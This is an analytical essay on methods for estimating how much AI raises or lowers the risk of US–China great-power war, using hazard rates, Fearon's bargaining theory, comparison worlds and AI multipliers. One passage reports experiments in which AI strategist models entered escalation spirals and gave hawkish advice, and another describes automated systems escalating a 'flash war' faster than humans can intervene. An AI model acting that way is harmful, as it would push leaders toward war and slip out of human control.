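# Methods for Estimating How Much AI Adds to the Risk of Great-Power War

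## What does it mean to say that AI adds to the risk of great-power war?

A great-power war is direct, large-scale fighting between the armed forces of two or more of the world's most powerful states. The two world wars are the usual examples. People who worry about AI and war are mostly thinking of the United States and China, which lead the world in AI and are already in dispute over Taiwan. Many of them think AI makes a war between the two more likely, and a few think it could make one less likely. To quantify either claim, we have to specify what counts as a war, how many years the estimate covers, and what the risk is being compared with.

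The definition of great-power war can by itself change the estimate a lot. *Great power conflict*, a profile from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists forecasts that users of the prediction site Metaculus had made by March 2023. They gave a 20% chance of a third world war before 2050, but their median date for the next great-power war was 2048, which means even odds over nearly the same period. The wording probably accounts for much of that gap. The world-war question required more than ten million deaths, while the great-power question required only a formal declaration of war between any two of the ten biggest military spenders, or press reports describing them as "at war".

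Requiring direct, large-scale fighting is stricter than requiring a declaration of war and looser than requiring ten million deaths. This test excludes the war in Ukraine, where Russia is fighting but the United States only sends weapons, and the deadly skirmishes between Chinese and Indian troops in 2020–21. It also excludes much of what people call conflict over AI, such as a cyberattack on a data centre or the assassination of a researcher, although such acts could start a great-power war.

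### Baseline, hazard rate and marginal contribution

The baseline is the probability or yearly rate of great-power war before any adjustment for AI. 80,000 Hours counts about two such wars per century over the past 500 years, or roughly 2% a year if the past rate continues. This yearly figure is a hazard rate, the chance that war begins in a given year if it has not begun already. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance of at least one outbreak in n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. At 2% a year, that is about 18% over ten years and 80% over eighty, whereas adding the yearly rates would give 20% and an impossible 160%.

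AI's marginal contribution is the probability of war if AI develops as expected, minus the probability in a stated comparison world. That comparison world, the no-AI counterfactual, might be one in which AI stops improving at a given date. In a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller asks whether the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks) will produce hostilities "that would not otherwise occur". If the chance of war in a world with advanced AI is 15%, we still need the chance in the comparison world to calculate how much AI adds.

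Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the chance of a great-power war over the next ten years is 10% in the no-AI counterfactual and 15% with AI as expected. One can report that effect in several ways:

- As a difference, AI adds 5 percentage points.
- As a ratio, AI multiplies the probability by 1.5, so war is "50% more likely".
- In odds, war goes from 1 to 9 (about 0.11) to 3 to 17 (about 0.18), so AI multiplies the odds by about 1.59.

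The added risk can also be expressed as a ratio of hazard rates, called the AI multiplier. A constant rate of about 1.05% a year gives a 10% chance of war over the decade, and about 1.61% a year gives 15%, so the multiplier is 1.54.

These figures all describe the same effect, and they give different results only when applied to a different baseline. A ratio of 1.5 adds one percentage point to a baseline of 2% and twenty to a baseline of 40%, but it raises a baseline of 70% to an impossible 105%. The odds factor never gives a probability above 100%, and it raises 70% to about 79%. The difference is the most useful figure for deciding how much the problem matters, because it is the extra chance of a war. The phrase "AI raises the risk by 5%" is best avoided, because it could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 10% to 10.5%.

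### Why states fight when a bargain would cost less

To judge whether AI changes the odds of war, an analyst needs some idea of what causes wars. The standard starting point is a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree on roughly the division that war would have produced, without fighting. In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100, and each can instead go to war, at a cost of $20, for a 50% chance of the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each of them, so both would be better off with any split that gives each side between $31 and $69. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides reached none of those deals. The value of the prize doesn't explain that, and neither does the lack of a world government to stop the war.

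Fearon finds two good answers. One is private information. If both players are certain they would win, war looks worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. Rational leaders who disagree that much should share what they know, but each side has information about its own forces and resolve that the other lacks, and each has a reason to misrepresent it because the side that looks stronger gets the better deal.

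Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff put its chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew how much its army had improved and had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses in the region, but it could not use this knowledge in negotiations. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and explaining the war plan would have helped them defeat it. So Russia made no real concessions, and Japan went to war.

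AI gives states more to hide. In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a rival can count missiles, but progress in AI is harder to observe because it sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. She expects the greatest danger in the years before AGI arrives, when governments must guess at each other's capabilities. She also thinks AGI could help by simulating how a rival would interpret a given move, which would bring the two sides' forecasts closer together. That benefit may be limited if Fearon is right that ignorance persists because states gain from concealment, since a better forecasting tool does not remove that gain. Kreps partly agrees, accepting that a state betting on a temporary edge may well resist openness.

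Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. Two rivals may agree completely about who is stronger today and who will be stronger in ten years, and still fight, because no deal they sign now will bind whichever is stronger then. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival has grown, not because it fears that its rival will invade.

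German leaders in 1914 watched Russia's army expand with this sort of dread. Russia might have gained by promising to limit its pressure on Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had good reason to break the promise, and nobody could have enforced it. Fearon thinks this problem made Berlin much more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

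AI could shift power further and faster than the growth of an army ever did. If a government expects AGI to give its rival weapons or economic growth that it cannot match, it has little reason to trust the rival's assurances. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to others. Fearon's model specifies exactly how large the expected shift in power must be before an attack looks worthwhile.

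Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift power that far between nuclear states. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a country able to destroy some of an attacker's cities remains dangerous to invade, no matter how good the attacker's drones are or how large its economy is. This is a serious reason to lower any estimate that rests on the commitment problem. But leaders act on what they believe AGI could do, and they may believe it could shift power further than it actually could.

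AI may affect both causes at once. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), groups AI's effects under deterrence and the projection of force, the resources behind national power, and states' ability to understand their surroundings. Changes in force and resources contribute to the commitment problem, while changes in what states can understand affect private information.

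Fearon also allowed that war could result from a prize that can't be divided, such as a throne, but he found this explanation less convincing, and Powell (2006) argues that such cases are commitment problems. The usual list therefore has two causes. Both assume that leaders weigh the costs to their whole country. Following the economist Chris Blattman, 80,000 Hours adds leaders who leave the costs to others, leaders who want glory or revenge, and leaders who misjudge their rivals. An estimate based only on Fearon's two causes omits these additional ones.

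### Four ways in which AI could be involved

In a preventive war, a state attacks to keep a rival from becoming stronger in the coming years. The commitment problem produces this kind of war. In a preemptive attack, a state strikes first because it believes that it will itself be attacked within hours or days. Fearon compares preemption to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

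Writers on AI do not use "preemptive" and "preventive" consistently. In Kreps and colleagues, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage uses "preemptive war" for a state's attack to keep a rival from reaching a threatening level of AI. Two chapters later, Mueller calls the same thing preventive. Adding a figure from each could therefore count a single war twice.

Fearon thinks preventive motives have historically been more common than preemptive ones, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Pure preemption is hard to find. European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first in July 1914, but Fearon does not find even them reasoning that this advantage made war unavoidable regardless of what diplomats agreed.

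Inadvertent escalation leads to a war that neither side set out to start, through error, misreading or uncontrolled incidents. On 27 October 1962, near the peak of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane got lost near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off in response. He realized his mistake and turned back before they met. Brundage describes an AI version of this risk, a "flash war", in which automated systems on the two sides react to each other faster than any person can intervene.

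Analysts disagree about how much this adds. Mueller leaves accidental war out of his analysis because he thinks the historical evidence against it is strong. 80,000 Hours agrees that most wars did not start by accident, but argues that the next one could. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as accidental. A president who orders a strike after a false alarm has chosen war, but because of an error. An analyst has to decide how to classify such a case before estimating anything.

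Finally, AI could change the odds of war between two great powers even if their reasons for fighting had nothing to do with AI. Taiwan is the obvious case. Mueller points out that in a war over the island either side might attack the other's AI industry, making AI a target but not the cause of the war. AI might also affect whether the war happens. Fearon thinks AI-aided targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan if China had it first. He guesses that the defender would gain more once both sides had it.

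AI's marginal contribution here is only the change in probability. If the chance of a war over Taiwan were 6% without further AI progress and 7% with it (these figures are also invented), AI would contribute one percentage point. For a preventive war over AGI, the whole probability counts, provided that the comparison world has no race to AGI, because there would then be nothing to prevent.

### The main methods

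Analysts have five main ways to turn these ideas into a probability. The simplest is to multiply a baseline hazard rate by an AI multiplier. The second, chained conditional decomposition, is to multiply the probabilities of successive steps toward war, each conditional on the steps before it. The third is to split the future by when AGI arrives and by takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The fourth is to model what leaders believe and how they would choose. For example, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of mathematical games and looks for each player's most likely actions. The fifth is to estimate the probabilities of deliberate and inadvertent war separately and combine them.

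| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline times AI multiplier | A yearly war rate; a judgement of how much AI raises or lowers it | Probability of war over a period, with and without AI | The route by which AI leads to war |
| Chained conditional decomposition | A probability for each step, given the earlier steps | Probability of war by one particular route | Other routes, and wars that AI prevents |
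| Conditioning on AGI date and takeoff speed | Probabilities for dates and speeds; a war risk for each case | A weighted average, and the cases that drive it | Any reason for the war risk in each case |
| Modelling leaders' beliefs | What leaders think AI can do, and what they stand to gain or lose | The conditions under which they attack | Accidents, and usually domestic politics |
| Separate estimates of deliberate and inadvertent war | A risk of chosen war; a rate of dangerous incidents and the chance that one escalates | A combined probability | Wars that are partly both, unless the analyst models the overlap |

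The methods overlap, and in practice analysts combine them. A weighted average over AGI dates needs a war risk for each date, which has to come from another source. A game-theory model of two governments specifies their moves and payoffs, but it gives a probability of war only after someone assigns probabilities to what the players believe.

### Why nobody can test the results directly

Estimates of the risk of great-power war are hard to check against outcomes. A meteorologist who forecasts a 30% chance of rain several hundred times can count how often it rained, but great-power wars have happened only about twice a century, and no states have fought one over AI. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, says that there can be no real test data for military questions of this kind. He adds that AGI might produce its own forecasts, but it would be very hard to tell whether they were better or badly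 misleading.

Waiting to see whether war breaks out would do little to show which estimate is right. Suppose, using the invented numbers again, that one analyst gives a 10% chance of war per decade and another gives 15%. A peaceful decade has a 90% chance on the lower estimate and an 85% chance on the higher, so it favours the lower one by a factor of only 1.06. If nothing else changed, it would take about 400 years of peace to favour the lower estimate by ten to one. Similarly, the long peace since 1945 does not show that the old rate of 2% a year no longer holds, because at that rate there was about a 20% chance of eighty years without a great-power war.

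A war would be stronger evidence, favouring the higher estimate by a factor of 1.5, but it would not show that AI had caused the war. To show that, we would have to see the same decade without AI.

A better theory of war would not remove this difficulty. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly decides whether a particular crisis ends in war. If he is right, even a perfect model would give only probabilities, and a single war or peaceful decade could not confirm or refute it. Analysts can still test some of an estimate's inputs by checking the counts of past wars, scoring old forecasts of AI progress, and observing how officers and AI systems behave in simulated crises.

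## Against which world without AI is the effect measured, and could AI lower the risk?

To estimate how much AI adds to the risk of war, an analyst has to compare the world with AI to an imagined world without it, which no one can observe. There are at least four candidates for that imagined world. Two people who agree about everything AI will do can still disagree about whether it makes war more likely, because they have different candidates in mind.

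### Four comparison worlds

In the simplest comparison world, AI stops improving on a given date, such as the end of 2026. Its effects would continue after that date because armed forces are still learning to use the systems they have. Pruet and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who thinks AI's military impact depends mostly on "the assimilation process" and less on the technology. We also have to specify whether leaders know about the freeze, because if they still expect a rival to build AGI next year, they have the same reasons to attack as before.

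Another candidate is a world in which AI keeps improving, but slowly. Slow progress would mean more years in which governments can't tell how far their rivals have got. If those are the dangerous years, the risk of war in this world may not be halfway between the risks in the frozen world and the expected one.

Another possible comparison is a world where AI improves as fast as expected but governments don't race each other for it. Avoiding a race would probably take global coordination, and *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an online essay, points out that leaders may be very reluctant to give up national autonomy even where such coordination requires it. An America and a China that had overcome this reluctance would probably also be less likely to fight over Taiwan. If we compared our world with theirs, we would blame the AI race for harm that comes from the hostility behind it.

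Finally, the comparison could be with a world where AI improves and armies use it, but leaders ignore it when deciding on war and peace. This isolates the effect of leaders' beliefs, which Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, treats as the main determinant of whether anyone attacks. But a leader who ignored a real change in military power would often misjudge who would win, which is itself a cause of war.

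Suppose the chance of a great-power war over the next ten years is 15% if AI develops as expected. This percentage and the others here are invented.

| Comparison world | Chance of war there | AI's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| AI frozen at the end of 2026 | 12% | +3 points |
| AI improves slowly | 17% | −2 points |
| AI without a race between states | 9% | +6 points |
| AI that leaders ignore | 13% | +2 points |

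Using the numbers in this table, an analyst could truthfully report that AI adds six points to the risk or removes two, depending on which world is the baseline. The right baseline depends on the decision being made. An official considering a slowdown of AI needs the slow world, and a diplomat considering a treaty against racing needs the world without a race. For a general estimate of what AI adds, the frozen world is usually best because it has a definite date and requires the fewest other changes.

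### Forecasts made in 2026 already include AI

Many estimates start from a current forecast of war and then adjust it for AI. This counts AI twice, because anyone forecasting war in 2026 already knows about AI. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, the closest it has ever been. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* attributes the move partly to fear of AI in nuclear decision-making. The clock does not give a probability, but forecasters who do are unlikely to have left AI out.

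Counting AI's effect twice can cause a large error. Suppose a panel gives a 12% chance of a great-power war in ten years. An analyst who thinks AI raises the yearly hazard rate by half applies that increase to the panel's estimate and reports 17.5%. If the panel had already made the same adjustment, the chance without AI was only about 8.2%, and AI added 3.8 points. The analyst's figure then applies the multiplier of 1.5 twice, which raises the hazard rate to 2.25 times its level without AI.

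In principle, one could undo this by dividing the panel's hazard rate by 1.5. That works only if we know how much the panelists allowed for AI, which they may not know themselves. Some will have thought hard about AGI, some about drones, and others will have only looked up how often wars happen.

Comparing new forecasts with ones made before AI was a concern doesn't solve the problem either, because other things have changed since then. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists several. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. India and Pakistan fought for days in May 2025, and India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. China is expanding its nuclear arsenal, and in July 2026 it tested a missile in the Pacific for only the third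 time. Changes like these could have led a forecaster to raise their estimate a good deal since 2022 without considering AI.

A better method is to ask the same forecasters for both the chance of war if AI progresses as they expect and the chance if it stops improving at the end of 2026. The difference is their estimate of AI's contribution, and it needs no separate adjustment.

The wording of the second question can mislead, though, because one of the likelier ways for AI progress to stop is a war over Taiwan that cuts off the supply of chips. Suppose AI stops improving in 4% of possible futures, half of them because researchers hit a technical limit and half because such a war broke out. If the risk of war is 10% in the futures with a technical limit, then the chance of war given that AI has stopped is 55%. A careless reader would conclude that AI progress prevents wars. The question therefore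 has to specify that AI stopped for a reason unrelated to war, such as an unforeseen technical limit.

### Chips and Taiwan

Even a well-worded question can't cleanly remove AI from the baseline for a war over Taiwan. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, which AI companies need to train and run their models. So AI has already changed what such a war would be about and what it would destroy.

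Taiwan's chip factories could raise or lower the risk of war. They make the island more valuable to capture, and they give the United States another reason to defend it. They also make a war more damaging for everyone who relies on the chips, including China. But the fewer advanced chips American export controls let China buy, the less it loses if the factories stop working. How much any of this matters depends on whether computing power will become a decisive resource for nations, which Pruet and colleagues list as unresolved. They ask, for example, whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing power could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace.

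Freezing AI at the end of 2026 would leave nearly all of this in place, since existing models would still need chips to run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a war over Taiwan is 7% if AI develops as expected and 6% if it is frozen. The 6% still includes the effects of the past decade's AI boom. Without that boom, the chance might have been 5% if the chip factories mainly make Taiwan more worth seizing, or 8% if they mainly deter an attack. AI's total effect would then be to raise the risk by two percentage points or lower it by one, and I know of no data that would settle which.

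An analyst can avoid this by reporting only the effect of AI progress after the freeze date, which is one point in this example. They can add that the baseline includes any effect AI has already had on the risk over Taiwan.

### Six paths to war

In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, a 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak of RAND examine six ways AI might contribute to war and conclude that none is likely to trigger a major war directly. In all six cases, they argue, the risk is limited because leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management mechanisms provide further safeguards. Most of the six also have a corresponding way in which AI could promote peace.

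AI might give a state such a large military or economic advantage that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression. Between great powers, nuclear deterrence is the main reason to doubt this. James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, does not expect AGI to make a disarming first strike reliable, because the attacker could not test it in realistic conditions and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep systems off networks. An advantage could also help keep the peace if the state that gains it is content with the status quo, because its rivals would have less hope of changing it by force.

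A state that is falling behind might attack before the shift in power is complete. Burdette and Demelash set out what would make such a preventive war more or less likely. Nuclear weapons deter this kind of attack too, and so does the belief that there is time to respond. Pruet and colleagues argue that, in a simple two-nation scenario where AI's benefits arrive gradually, the weaker side loses by attacking and can tolerate the result of waiting. If AI spread quickly to countries that were behind, they would also have less reason to attack.

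War could plausibly seem easier to start if robots did more of the fighting and fewer people died, but there is some evidence against this. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on the Russian public's support for a hypothetical military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence. Public support is only one of the restraints on a government, and the survey was about an intervention rather than a great-power war. In a war between nuclear powers, though, the possible loss of cities matters most, and robots do nothing to reduce that danger. A promise to defend an ally may also be more believable if fewer soldiers would die keeping it, and so deter an attack.

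Economic and social upheaval caused by AI might tempt leaders to deflect anger towards a foreign enemy. Some of the experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried that governments could use AI to manipulate information and drive a population to war. But leaders who want a distraction have safer options than attacking another great power, and a government facing unrest at home may want to avoid conflict abroad. If AI makes most people richer, it could also reduce the anger. I expect estimates for this pathway to be closer to guesswork than those for the other five.

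AI systems might also start or escalate a crisis by taking military actions that nobody intended. RAND's analysis relies on human oversight and leaders' habit of containing crises to limit this risk. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their earlier argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command presents opportunities as well as risks. A better warning system, for instance, could catch a false alarm that a tired officer would have believed. Perry World House also credits fear of military AI, along with wider concern about AI safety, with giving momentum to international cooperation that has made modest progress on nuclear risk while traditional arms control has stalled.

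Finally, AI advisers might give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice. The experiments in *AI as Strategist* (2026) suggest that even models that identify the risk of escalation can enter spirals towards conflict. They also suggest that AI agents could in future trade dozens of moves a day, too fast for people to keep control. Leaders can overrule bad advice if they have time to recognise it. Good advice could prevent a war, for example by helping a president foresee how the other side would interpret a troop movement.

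The article's conclusion is easy to misuse in an estimate, because a pathway that probably won't cause a war can still increase a small baseline risk by a large proportion. If the chance of war is 5% without AI and 6% with it, war remains unlikely, but AI has made it a fifth more likely.

Estimating the effect only from a list of ways AI could cause war also biases the result upward. An analyst who gives each pathway a probability and combines them cannot get a negative total, because no entry can be less than zero. Suppose the risk of war without AI is 12% and the six pathways together add three percentage points. If AI also prevents a third of the wars that would otherwise have happened, that removes four points. AI then lowers the risk by one point overall, but an analyst working only from the list would report a three-point increase.

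### Would it be safer for AGI to arrive sooner?

In Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps makes the most direct case that AI progress could reduce the risk. She thinks the ambiguous years before AGI are the most dangerous, so she argues that getting through them quickly could be safer than prolonging them. She compares them to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

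To illustrate the argument with numbers, suppose the hazard rate of war is 1% a year without AI, 1.5% during the ambiguous period and 0.8% once AGI has arrived. These rates are invented, but Kreps thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If AGI takes 25 years to arrive, the chance of war over the next 30 years is about 34%. If it takes five, the chance is about 24%. Without AI, it would be about 26%, so AI adds about eight percentage points if it develops slowly and removes about two if it develops quickly.

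Much of this depends on the rate after AGI arrives. If it stayed at 1.5%, reaching AGI sooner would make no difference, and if it rose, reaching AGI sooner would increase the risk. Kreps expects the rate to fall because AGI would help leaders foresee the consequences of their actions. She acknowledges that AGI might reinforce leaders' misperceptions if they treated its output as neutral truth, and that a rare error could compound through a chain of decisions.

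The calculation also assumes that hurrying does not make the ambiguous years more dangerous. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks it does, because companies and countries that race will cut corners on safety and security, and because the pace of change will make international crises likely. In the example above, the rate during the five fast years would have to rise from 1.5% to about 4.3% to cancel out the gain from passing through them sooner. Brundage might well accept that near-tripling, since he expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

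Kreps's case for speed also depends on openness, because she assumes that governments can observe signs of a rival's progress, such as published test results and the amount of computing power it uses. A fast race in secret would bring none of the benefit she describes and most of the danger Brundage describes. Her argument therefore supports the view that AI lowers the risk of war only in futures where rivals can see each other's progress, and an analyst should weight it by how likely they think those futures are.

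### Can better prediction prevent wars?

Kreps's hope that AI will help leaders foresee consequences fits Fearon's theory that private information is a cause of war. In Fearon's example, two players can either divide $100 or fight over it at a cost of $20 each. If both think they have a 75% chance of winning, war looks worth $55 to each of them, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. If better forecasts lowered each side's estimate to 65%, they would still disagree about who would win, but war would look worth only $45 to each, leaving $10 of room for a deal.

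If AI also cuts the cost of fighting from $20 to $5, war is worth $60 to each side at a 65% chance of winning, and there is again no deal that both would accept. AI could therefore improve everyone's forecasts and still make war more likely by making it cheaper.

*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a post from a Stanford summer research project, cites indirect evidence that better information makes states less likely to fight. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke found in 2021 that states with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to get into military disputes with high casualties. The post rightly treats this as weak support, since countries that can afford such satellites differ from others in many ways.

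The post nevertheless predicts little change between great powers, because states would still gain from concealment, as in Fearon's theory. When satellites made the physical world more transparent, states could turn to other forms of secrecy and espionage, such as hacking. The post also cites a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states that start with no secrets choose to create some, for example by arming unpredictably. A great power could do this in response to AI more easily than a small one, so the post expects AI to reduce wars between strong and weak states but not between equals.

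Monitoring is more promising, according to the post. If AI made it easy to check whether a state was keeping an agreement, and to renegotiate when circumstances changed, treaties would be easier to make and war would look worse by comparison. This would also help somewhat with the commitment problem. Detecting a broken promise early is useful while the other side can still respond, but less so once power has already shifted.

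Better prediction could encourage an attack. Pruet and colleagues note that a clearer view of the situation can support confidence in victory. A false view can do the same. Patrick Cronin of the Hudson Institute worries that predictive AI might convince Chinese officers that they had found a "peaceful" way to take more control over Taiwan, though American leaders might not behave as the model predicted. Washington and Beijing would probably each use their own systems. If each trusted only its own forecasts, AI could leave them disagreeing as much as before, but with more confidence.

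Pruet and colleagues report that AI can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts. Such tests mostly use questions that resolve within months, which are plentiful. They don't measure how well AI can predict the winner of a war between great powers, so leaders would have to take that ability on trust.

### Four military competitions

AI's effects on how armies fight are also mixed. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, examines quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralized versus decentralized command, and cyber offence versus cyber defence. The report is about who gains an advantage in war, so anyone using it to estimate the risk of war would also have to judge how each advantage affects the decision to start one.

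Quantity becomes more important relative to quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a summary of the report, describes 300 excellent autonomous jets, each able to destroy nine enemies for every loss, against 950 cheaper drones. Under Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War era, a force's strength is its individual quality times the square of its numbers. The jets' strength is therefore 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left. The model assumes that every jet and drone can fight at once, which favours the larger side.

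The lower cost is new. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s. Whether this makes war more likely depends on which side benefits, since cheap drones could help China overwhelm Taiwan's defences or help Taiwan sink an invasion fleet.

AI helps forces hide more than it helps their enemies find them, contrary to a common fear that it will make the battlefield transparent. The report describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements to confuse the enemy's AI. To find the real forces, the enemy has to combine data from many sensors into one picture, a problem so hard in the general case that more computing power can't guarantee an answer in time. If nuclear forces can hide better, a disarming first strike looks less attractive.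 Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* recounts an argument by Edward Geist, also of RAND, that nuclear deterrence can hold for this reason.

But forces that are harder to find are also harder for a rival to assess, and Fearon's theory implies that this makes bargaining harder. The prediction may also be wrong. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. That would mean a century of progress by 2040, and missile submarines, which depend on being hard to detect, might no longer be safe.

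The report predicts little change in how armies are commanded. Senior leaders will still set objectives and local units will still decide how to reach them, because each level has information the other lacks, and more intelligence at headquarters doesn't change that. I would give command almost no weight in estimating whether AI raises or lowers the risk of war.

AI may benefit defenders in cyberspace, because it could help programmers write software with far fewer flaws. That should reduce the risk of war if it makes governments more confident that their warning and command systems will work in a crisis. But the AI tools themselves become targets, and an attacker who took over a system's AI security monitor could get into everything it protects.

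### An estimate that can go below zero

AI could raise or lower the risk of war, so an estimate of its effect should allow for a negative result. The easiest way to do this is to replace a single AI multiplier with a range of possible values, including some below 1. A multiplier of 0.8 means that AI lowers the yearly rate of war by a fifth, and a multiplier of 1.25 means that AI raises the rate by a quarter.

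A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the multiplier, suits this purpose because it never produces a negative rate of war and treats halving and doubling as changes of equal size. As an invented example, suppose the ten-year baseline risk is 10% in a world where AI is frozen at the end of 2026. An analyst's best guess for the multiplier is 1.2, and they are 90% sure that the true value lies between 0.6 and 2.4.

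| AI multiplier | Chance of war in ten years | AI's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.1% | −3.9 points |
| 1.2 | 11.9% | +1.9 points |
| 2.4 | 22.3% | +12.3 points |

On this distribution, there is about a one-in-three chance that AI makes war less likely. The average chance of war over the whole distribution is still about 13%, higher than the 11.9% from the best guess alone, because the bad outcomes are further from the baseline than the good ones. With a 10% baseline, AI can lower the chance of war by ten percentage points at most, but could in theory raise it by ninety.

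The range should come from the arguments, not from a wish to look balanced. One way to build it is to assign one multiplier to the effects that raise the risk and another to the effects that lower it, then multiply the two. If preventive motives and accidents multiply the rate by 1.5, and better prediction and monitoring multiply it by 0.8, the combined multiplier is 1.2. Someone who disagrees can then say which of the two numbers they would change. Anyone who thinks AI can only increase the risk would have to set the second multiplier to exactly 1, which is a strong claim given how many of the arguments imply that AI could either raise or lower the risk.

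## How does multiplying a baseline war rate by an AI factor work?

This method multiplies a baseline rate of great-power war by a factor for AI's effect on that rate. The arithmetic is quick, but estimating the inputs is harder because the historical record supports only a rough baseline and there is very little evidence about the AI factor.

### A baseline built from past wars

Stephen Clare, who wrote the great-power profile for 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2022 the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%. He started from the historical average of two such wars a century but doubted that it still held, so he split his confidence between two hypotheses.

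Under the constant-risk hypothesis, the underlying rate is still 2% a year and the world has been lucky since 1945. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller defended this view in his book *Only the Dead*, where he found no clear long-run trend in how often states fight. Under the durable-peace hypothesis, nuclear deterrence, trade and international institutions have made great-power wars much rarer. Clare assumes they have cut the rate by 80%, to 0.4% a year.

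Before taking the peace since 1945 into account, he puts a 65% probability on constant risk and 35% on durable peace. The chance of getting through 77 years without a war is 21% under constant risk, at 2% a year, and 73% under durable peace, at 0.4% a year. After updating on the long peace, he puts 35% on constant risk and 65% on durable peace. Weighting the two forecasts by these probabilities gives a 45% chance of war in the next 77 years. If he had started with 40% on constant risk, the result would have been 35%, the same as his 2022 estimate.

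How we classify the Korean War matters more than that. American and Chinese troops fought each other on a large scale there, but Clare's calculation treats the period since 1945 as free of great-power war. If Korea counted, the same method would give a 73% probability that the risk has stayed constant and about a 65% chance of another great-power war by 2100. One can reasonably exclude Korea on the grounds that China was not yet a great power.

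The average of two wars a century also depends on a strict definition. Jack Levy, one of the scholars behind it, counted "general wars", which involve at least two-thirds of the great powers. A war between the United States and China alone might not qualify, so the historical rate for wars of that kind may be higher than 2% a year.

### From a century to a decade

Clare's 35% estimate covers the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. If the risk is the same every year, the hazard rate is 1 − (1 − 0.35)^(1/78), or about 0.55% a year. The chance of war in any ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.0055)^10, or about 5.4%.

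The AI factor multiplies the yearly rate of war. If AI raises the rate by half, to 0.83% a year, the ten-year chance of war becomes 8.0%, of which AI adds 2.6 percentage points. If AI triples the rate, to 1.65% a year, the ten-year chance becomes 15.3%, of which AI adds ten points. Both factors are invented, and the calculation assumes that each stays the same for the decade, although AI's effect will probably change as the technology does.

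Over ten years, tripling the 5.4% probability instead of the rate gives 16.1%, close to the correct 15.3%. Over the full 78 years, it would give 105%, when the correct figure is 73%. Tripling the rate triples the expected number of wars, but many of the extra wars happen in futures that already had one, so they don't raise the chance of at least one war.

Converting a long-range forecast to a single annual rate can also understate the risk in the next few years. Clare's forecast of 45% over 77 years converts to 0.77% a year, or a ten-year chance of 7.5%. But the 45% is an average of two possible worlds, one dangerous and one fairly safe. If we calculate the ten-year chance for each world and then take the weighted average, we get 8.9%. This is higher because the dangerous world is likely to have its first war early, which puts more of the combined risk in the first decades. An AI factor of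 3 widens the gap, raising the single-rate estimate to 20.9% and the two-world average to 23.5%.

### Cutting the figure down to the United States and China

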